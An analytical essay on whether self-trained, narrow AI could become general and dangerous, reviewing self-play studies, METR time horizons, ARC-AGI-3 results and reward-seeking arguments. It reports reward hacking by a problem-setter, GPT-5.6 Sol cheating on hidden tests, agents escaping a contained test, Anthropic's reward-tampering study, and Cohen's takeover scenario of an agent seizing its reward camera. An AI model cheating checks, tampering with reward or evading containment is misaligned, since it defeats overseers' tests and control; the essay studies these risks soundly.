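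Every problem involves a program p, an input i and the output o that the program returns. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one. If the input is 3, the output is 7. The model practises three types of problem:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input 3 and has to predict 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 7 and has to find an input that produces it.
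- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also gives the right outputs for other inputs.

Python software runs each proposed program and records the output, so the proposer does not supply the answers and cannot mislabel a problem. The software rejects programs that crash, load certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. Python also checks the solver's answers. In abduction, it accepts any input that produces the right output.

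A correct answer earns the solver 1. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1

r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. If two succeed, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75, and if seven succeed, it gets 0.125. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, it gets nothing, since the solver would learn little from a problem that is too easy or too hard. Zhao and colleagues wanted to encourage problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver nearly always fails.

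Training then makes a response more likely if it scored above the average for its role and type of problem. The researchers supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model later invented problems about text, search and the areas of triangles.

Zhao and colleagues trained the models only on code, then tested them on six sets of mathematics problems to see whether the skill would carry over. The Qwen models are from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama is from Meta. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

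| Starting model | Maths average before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 18.8 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

So practice at one kind of problem improved performance at another, whereas AlphaZero's chess training could not improve its play at Go. Models that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths. That comparison slightly favours the Absolute Zero Reasoner, because four of those six models started from a version of Qwen that already averaged 37.0 in maths.

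Alibaba had reached the same figure of 37.0 by training the 7B model to follow instructions, and self-play took the plain version only slightly higher, to 38.4. Both kinds of training may largely have brought out mathematical ability that the model had picked up from human text. The "zero" in the name refers to the problems used after pretraining. Without pretraining, the network would have had random parameters and could not have written valid Python programs to practise on. The weakest starting model also gained least, as one would expect if self-play builds on existing ability. Three models trained on human-written maths problems had higher maths averages than either 7B version, between 41.6 and 45.8.

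The Llama version also produced some disturbing text, including a passage of reasoning that gave the aim as to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and say it shows the need for oversight. It does show that a reward for correct answers doesn't stop the model from writing strange things on the way to them, but it is poor evidence of a plan or a goal. Llama had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which surely included stories about scheming machines, and in this experiment it could only set and answer Python exercises. To blame self-training, researchers would need to know how often such passages appeared before and after it. They could infer a goal only if the model worked towards it consistently in different situations.

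### When the problem-setter games its reward

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can keep improving by writing slightly harder problems for itself, using much longer training runs than earlier studies had. They collected 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check line by line, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver, to prove them. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a second copy of the model, the conjecturer, wrote a simpler related problem. The conjecturer's reward was again higher for problems that the solver could prove only occasionally.

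Over a long run, this reward led the conjecturer to produce more and more statements with long, convoluted conclusions, often several claims joined by "or". Such conclusions appeared in fewer than 10% of the original theorems but eventually in more than 80% of the invented ones, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver could prove many of these problems, and they were difficult enough to earn a reward, but proving them did not help it with the theorems it was supposed to learn. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

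Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the guide, to score each invented problem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward became the product of the two scores, so a hard but useless problem no longer paid well. Its problems then stayed close to the originals in length and form. To estimate how far each method could go, the researchers fitted this curve to the share of theorems proved:

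R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

C is the number of proof attempts so far, R₀ is the share proved at the start, M marks the midpoint of the rise, and B sets its steepness. As C grows, M / C shrinks towards zero and R(C) approaches the ceiling, A. The guide raised the estimated ceiling slightly, from 65.5% to 67.1%, but the estimates moved by about 1.1% when the researchers left out a random half of the data.

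The full method still did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more theorems than a model almost a hundred times its size could prove with four tries per theorem. It also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Self-play can therefore take a model beyond what it could do at the start, but the fitted curve levels off with about a third of the theorems unproved.

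Much of the guidance came from people. The theorems were mostly translations of existing maths problems, and the researchers wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they looked for flaws in the invented problems. When they removed the guide and stopped showing the conjecturer the unsolved theorems, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. This version is the closest to the forecast, since the model practised on whatever problems it invented. The test measured only progress on the chosen theorems, so the model might have improved at something else, but practising on its own problems did not lead it to harder mathematics that people cared about.

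The solver can also stall the process. With one common training method, its answers quickly became almost identical across attempts. It then solved each problem either every time or never, and the conjecturer got no reward in either case. Keeping the conjecturer fixed avoids reward hacking, but the solver soon learns everything it can from that conjecturer's problems.

### Checking the answers

Lean at least guaranteed that a proof marked correct was correct. Without such a check, a model can learn to repeat its own mistakes. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) followed two maths models that trained, without a proposer, on answers they had produced and selected themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse. Yu and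 colleagues think that wrong answers built up in the training data because each round reused earlier answers as if they were right.

They also examined the questions that language models generate without examples. Each model's questions clustered in their own way, which suggests that pretraining determines much of what a model will practise. They scored variety by estimating how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. A proposer that drew on a whole set of human-written examples scored 29.1. A self-trained model may therefore keep returning to subjects it has already learned.

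The broadest evidence that checking matters comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It ranks the signals that can guide self-improvement. The strongest are formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, and the weakest is a model's unaided opinion of its own work. A verifier is anything that reliably checks whether an answer is right. The survey concludes that the stronger the signal, the stronger the improvement researchers have demonstrated. For example, models that review their own reasoning without outside help generally fail to correct it and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation, repeated revision made the text more fluent but did much less to fix errors of meaning.

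This is an observation about a body of research, not a measured law. Chen and colleagues sorted the papers largely by automatic rules, with one person making corrections. About three-quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. AI companies may also have stronger unpublished methods. Still, the individual experiments fit the pattern. Self-play has worked best with chess rules, Python and Lean, which can all be used to check millions of attempts with little computation and almost no errors.

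### Why climate and war have no rulebook

Even the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which instruments measure very accurately, is not a good test of a plan. A large coal-fired power station emits roughly 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and it takes almost 8 billion tonnes to raise the concentration by one part per million. Closing the station would change the reading by less than a thousandth of a part per million each year, while the seasons alone move the reading at Mauna Loa in Hawaii by about six parts per million. A learner could get quicker feedback from the emissions at each chimney, but it could then improve its score by moving production to a country that nobody was monitoring.

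For nuclear war the feedback is even poorer. Suppose one policy carries a 1% risk of war each year and another halves it to 0.5%. The chance of 80 years without a war is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, under the first policy and 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%, under the second, so 80 years of peace would be only weak evidence that the safer policy was in place. A learner rewarded for each peaceful year would receive the same reward whether peace came from good diplomacy or from luck despite bad diplomacy.

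Ordinary office work has a milder version of the problem. *Echo* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from their users, points out that an agent in an open environment can see what its action changed but has no automatic way to tell whether the change served the task's real purpose. A person has to judge that, which is slower than running a Python program.

If a simulator judged the system's climate plans, the hard part would be predicting how voters, companies and governments would respond to a policy, and for that it would rely on its developers' guesses. The physics is fairly well understood, and simplified climate models can simulate a century in less than a second. Training would make errors in the guesses more harmful, because a system that searches millions of plans will tend to find those that score well only because of such errors. For example, if the simulator left out public protest,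 an overnight ban on petrol might score very well.

A war simulator would have to represent what leaders believe and conceal, and what they think their opponents are concealing. There have been few nuclear crises to check it against. A system trained on simulated leaders might become very good at handling them and still fail with real ones, much as KataGo's training against itself left it vulnerable to attacks it had rarely faced. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. This supports learning from real experience, but an AI could hardly learn about nuclear crises that way.

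Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful about subjects without a formal verifier. They suggest that one model could set a goal, another generate a simulated world and a third judge the result. They note that people often learn from problems they set themselves, even though they check their own answers imperfectly. But training puts far more pressure on the judge than students put on themselves. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 examples designed to test whether length, formatting or tone would mislead them. Without a written marking guide, the models chose the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. With a guide, they did so 64% to 84% of the time. Even the best of them would make many mistakes that a model in training could exploit.

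Some parts of the climate problem have good tests. A laboratory can measure how much charge a battery holds, and software can check the design of an electricity grid against known physical laws. Self-training could make a system very good at such work without teaching it how to govern a country or manage a crisis. The lack of a verifier is therefore a serious obstacle for a system that learns climate policy or nuclear strategy only through practice, but less so for a language model, which has already learned something about both subjects from human text and can improve its reasoning by training on code and mathematics.

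## Does narrowness still describe the strongest systems of 2026?

Whether a language model still counts as narrow depends on which limit the word refers to. It can mean that a system has no concept of people or the world, has no goal outside its task, is not competent at long and varied work, or has no access to tools and infrastructure it could act through.

AlphaZero has all four limits. Its inputs describe a board, its training rewarded only winning, it can do no other work, and its outputs are moves in a game. A system can also have some of these limits without the others. Wiener's machine for push-button war had access to weapons but was still limited in the other three ways. Connecting AlphaZero to a power grid would also give it access, but it would still have no concept of electricity or of the people who use it.

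The language-model agents of 2026 have concepts of people and the world. They can explain how a fuel tax might anger voters or why an officer might refuse an order. For safety, whether this is real understanding matters less than whether an agent can act on it. Companies also give many agents access to a web browser, a command line and accounts on internal systems. The agents' goals and competence are harder to judge.

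### Breadth first, practice afterwards

In pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training loss for each word is

loss = −log p(the word that actually came next)

The loss falls as the model gives the right word a higher probability, from 1.39 at 25% to 0.69 at 50%. Predicting the next word well in a news report that reads "after a week of protests over the fuel tax, the government" takes some knowledge of governments and protests. Other texts call for chemistry, grammar or military history. Training strengthens whatever internal features reduce the loss. While AlphaZero learned nothing outside chess under this rule, a language model becomes broad because people have written about almost everything.

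Developers then train the model on examples of helpful answers and then apply reinforcement learning. Some of the reward comes from ratings of the model's answers, but much of it now comes from mathematics and programming problems with verifiers, including long tasks in which the model uses tools. Like the Absolute Zero Reasoner's self-play, this stage depends on pretraining, which lets the model succeed often enough to learn from its successes.

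In the forecast, general ability grows out of practice in a small domain, but current systems acquired general ability first, from human text. That counts against the forecast as a description of how AI became broad. It is not very reassuring, though, since the order in which a system acquired its abilities doesn't change what it can do.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of competence at long work comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt many of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One can write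 the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the chance that the model succeeds, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour one.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Agents usually finish much faster, so it isn't the length of time an agent can work without supervision. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

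In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The formula shows why very long horizons are hard to estimate. If the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours and a model solves 80% of them, its horizon is 64 hours when the slope b is 1, but 256 hours when b is 0.5. A small uncertainty about the slope becomes a large one about the horizon because the 50% point lies beyond any task the model has attempted.

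Equal multiples on METR's scale also do not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent doublings more impressive than some earlier ones, but it also makes extrapolating the trend to weeks and months riskier.

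Cheating is another complication. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one case the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

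Russell observed that chess programs never try to bribe the referee. In a programming task, an automated test acts as the referee, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on it. This shows that a limited task no longer confines an agent to the methods its designers had in mind. It is not evidence that the model had a goal outside its task, since cheating was still a way to score well on that task.

### Unfamiliar games

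METR's tasks resemble work that models practise during training. The ARC Prize Foundation instead designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to test how well a system learns in unfamiliar situations. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than how much the model reasoned.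 With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best Standard result.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software retained its reasoning and condensed its history. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses. On the same harness as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times as high.

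The Standard result is the right one for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter result is more informative for judging risk, because anyone who deploys an agent will want it to remember its own work. The gap between the two results also shows that improving the software around a model can remove its apparent limits without any new training.

ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. In the Provider Adapter harness, at its maximum reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. It therefore learned from less experience than people did, whereas AlphaZero, with its 44 million practice games, needed far more than people do. But ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them changes its mind or hides its intentions, as a government might.

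### Where the competence gives out

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call models "jagged" if they perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. METR's latest tests show a related pattern. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the time-horizon work on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

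The lack of a verifier explains much of this. A good choice of research direction, for example, is hard to reward because it may take a year to find out whether it was good.

The same unevenness appears inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Russian technology site iXBT gives further figures from the report in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Together they show how much the type of work matters:

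| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without help (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29 |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25 |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to attack forecasts that rely on METR's benchmark. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's trend give tasks 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

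Part of the gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That difference in speed cannot account for a 33-fold gap, and METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software applies a fixed test. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. However, his figures may understate progress. OpenAI acknowledges that staff may change the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improve, and harder tasks would lower the success rate.

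### Can skill at AI research widen into everything else?

A model that is good at programming and experiments can help build its successor, which AlphaZero could not do with its skill at chess. The successor may have a wider range of abilities, even if the first model's own skills stay narrow. This is the most plausible defense of the forecast's claim that a limited skill becomes general.

AI already does much of the routine work. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. iXBT reports that the average amount of agent work per OpenAI researcher has grown from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays each day. People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers who work on safety and the later stages of training credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining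 specialists had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

METR has tried to measure the effect of this help. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal staff polls with estimates of up to 12 times, because a person who works faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

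Outsiders can't check the most important part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

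Even a real doubling would not mean that progress now drives itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition for that. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. Let C be the capability of the models, and Ȧ the rate at which A improves. An elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. With the number of researchers and the amount of computing held constant, growth in A speeds up by itself if

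ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(A→C) × ε(C→Ȧ) > 1

The ε(A→Ȧ) term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is often weak because the easy ideas are found first. The product describes the AI loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which find better algorithms. In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.3 and each link in the loop has a strength of 0.7. The total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, so growth gradually slows. If each link strengthens to 0.9, the total is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.11 and growth accelerates.

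Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. To meet it, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate, from reports of how much agents help engineers, that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over 14 points, roughly a year's progress, 9% a point compounds to a factor of 3.3 and 15% to about 7. AI can therefore make research several times more productive and still fall short of the threshold, although they believe the effect has been growing and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

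Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration after it has begun. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, the total would fall by only half. Human judgement, experiments that need many chips, or scarce data could each limit progress in the same way.

The distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow and broad capabilities matters more for the forecast. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so it could run very fast and produce systems that excel at mathematics, code and training other models, without comparable gains at running a factory or negotiating with a government. They admit that this clean division is a simplification and that progress on checkable tasks may eventually improve the other abilities too.

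### The argument over generality

Several well-known sceptics think that AI agents' success at software will not extend to other kinds of work, or not soon. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves. He wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data and to plan using an internal model of what their actions will cause. Neither the agents' success at software nor ARC-AGI-3 has much bearing on his argument, since ARC-AGI-3's simple games are nothing like a kitchen or a construction site.

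Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well near their training examples and fail unpredictably further away, so reliable intelligence will also need explicit symbols and rules. Astra coped with the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 partly by inventing a compact algebraic notation for their rules, and when it had a tool for running code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. This could count against Marcus, because a neural network did it, or in his favour, because the network used symbols.

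In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, says that we are getting very close to being outsmarted. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Mitchell is describing present systems across everything people do, while Tegmark is describing where they are heading.

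The best argument for expecting generality soon is compatible with most of what sceptics say about current systems. It requires only that AI keep getting better at AI research, after which the improved systems would fix the remaining weaknesses. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included, so people who judge by public products are relying on older evidence.

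Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who says that a naive reading of some of the evidence implies extreme superintelligence within a year. The reading is naive because it assumes that an acceleration on checkable tasks will continue and that broad competence will follow. Mowshowitz himself warns, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Results on the METR tasks that called for judgement are a reason to doubt that broad competence will follow, although they show only what models could do in November 2026.

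### The limit that remains

The strongest systems are still poor at long and varied work, and this now limits the risk most. They know enough about people and the world that ignorance no longer provides any protection. Having no goal outside their task provides some, but a user can give an agent almost any goal in a sentence. People largely decide what these systems can access, but they can't enforce those limits perfectly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that should have contained them.

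Removing humanity would take a long series of steps in many fields, most of them without a verifier. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each stage of a 30-stage plan would complete the whole plan about 0.1% of the time. It would do better if it noticed its mistakes and tried again, but some mistakes would alert people. At 99% per stage, the same plan would succeed about 74% of the time, so the protection provided by an agent's unreliability could last for years and then disappear after a fairly small improvement.

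## What would such a system be trying to achieve?

Even a system reliable enough to complete a 30-stage plan would need a reason to remove humanity. In the forecast, that reason is a fixed goal about the climate or nuclear war, but self-play does not produce such a goal. It strengthens whatever behavior led to wins. If AlphaZero somehow became far more capable, it would still tend to win board games, but it would have no goal involving nuclear weapons.

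People would have to give the system the goal of reducing nuclear risk. They could reward it during training whenever the risk fell, or train a general model first and then tell it in words what to do. Training can also leave a system pursuing a learned proxy, which is something that accompanied the reward during training, instead of the reward itself. The forecast can come true only if one of these sources produces a lasting goal about the world itself.

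### The magic box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a reward can give an agent the wrong goal even if the people who choose the reward make no mistake. Cohen and Hutter give a simple version of the argument in *The Conversation*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent starts with no model of the world, so it has to learn which actions raise the number.

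Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Reward may equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model because the box is some way from the agent's own computer. Or it may equal the number that reaches the camera, the proximal model. The two numbers have always been the same, so both models predict the past equally well, and the agent's odds stay where they started:

P(proximal | past) / P(distal | past) = P(proximal) / P(distal)

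The agent could test the distal model by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the reward is 1, the distal model is wrong. From then on, the agent maximises the number the camera reads, regardless of the state of the world.

The value of this experiment depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent receives 0.6 points of reward a day for honest work, would receive 1 a day if it controlled the camera, and loses one point by running the experiment. If it gives the proximal model a 10% chance of being correct, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 points a day, and the agent recovers the lost point after 25 days. If it gives the model a one-in-a-billion chance, recovering the point takes 2.5 billion days.

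The full argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen explains most of them in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias against the proximal model.
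4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that control.

In this argument, people die because the agent can always make its reward slightly more secure. Raising the chance of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ still raises the expected total, so the agent keeps spending energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might switch it off. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth and leave none for us.

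The last two assumptions largely overlap with the forecast's final claim, that the system has the means to remove people, so the argument cannot be evidence for that claim. The third assumption is less likely to hold for a narrow system. Cohen thinks it would fail for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. But the proximal model would be much less far-fetched for a system that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work.

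Designers can also build agents that violate some of the assumptions. An agent that cares only about the next hour's reward has little time to take over anything, though Cohen warns that it might have time to disable the clock that ends the hour. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act. The second assumption fails for this agent because it treats experiments with unknown consequences as too dangerous to try.

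In the climate case, this argument does not support the forecast. Suppose an agent's reward depended on the carbon dioxide readings at Mauna Loa. By Cohen's reasoning, the agent would learn that its reward depends on the reading, whatever the air contains, and would take control of the instrument. It might still kill people to stop them from repairing the instrument, but it would have no reason to lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

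### Does training produce a reward seeker?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes that trained agents generally pursue reward. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees with him, arguing that a broad range of algorithms produce agents that optimise reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, records their disagreement.

The case against reward seeking begins with what reward does inside a training algorithm. In the simplest policy-gradient method, which belongs to a family that developers commonly use on language models, each action changes the network's parameters θ by

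Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. The reward r and a small constant α set the size of the step. The training software does this calculation, and the network need not contain a representation of reward.

If a robot earns reward for sealing methane leaks, training strengthens whatever made it find and seal them. The robot may later learn that a technician delivers the reward by pressing a button, but training has never rewarded it for pressing buttons. It might even avoid the button, since being rewarded for pressing it would train the robot to stop sealing leaks. On this view, people who expect the robot to seize the button mistake reward, which shaped its habits, for the goal of its plans.

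Cohen argues that some tasks require an agent to think about where reward comes from. On the podcast Hear This Idea, he imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to spend the first few attempts finding out what earns reward and the rest earning it. An agent that learned to do this across many games would have practised the kind of reasoning needed to trace its reward to the camera.

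The interviewers raised evolution as a counterexample. It selected people for leaving descendants, but few people organise their lives around having as many as possible. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and adapts organisms only to events that have happened. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for people to have evolved in response to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such circumstances in advance and adjust the agent accordingly. This is a good reason to expect future algorithms to shape agents' goals more accurately than evolution shaped people's, but those goals could still be either reward or something that nearly always accompanies it.

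Whether reward guides an agent's decisions depends on the algorithm. MuZero chooses moves by predicting the reward they will lead to, so reward, or at least a learned estimate of it, guides its decisions. The objection better fits an agent that only repeats behaviour its training strengthened. Even an agent that plans ahead may have no reason to rewrite its reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, study when such an incentive arises and how designers can remove it. One method is to make the agent score all its plans with its current reward function. A plan to replace that function with one that always returns 1 then scores badly if the useful work would stop. This method doesn't solve the problem of the sheet of paper in front of the camera, because the sheet leaves the function unchanged and gives it false input.

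Language models weaken the objection, as Turner has since accepted. The text they are first trained on discusses reward, so they may already reason about it before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen that reasoning. The evidence so far shows little direct tampering. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an Anthropic study, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist. The study then gave the model access to its own reward code, which the model altered in well under 1% of trials.

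Reward hacking in a looser sense is common, as in GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests. But a model that extracts the expected answer to a programming task has found an illegitimate way to pass, and it may not be aiming to increase the number that training software would record. Aiming to pass and aiming to increase that number usually produce the same behaviour, and researchers don't yet have a dependable way to tell them apart.

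### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the far end.

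*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. With the coin in random places, the trained agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often a player gets the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

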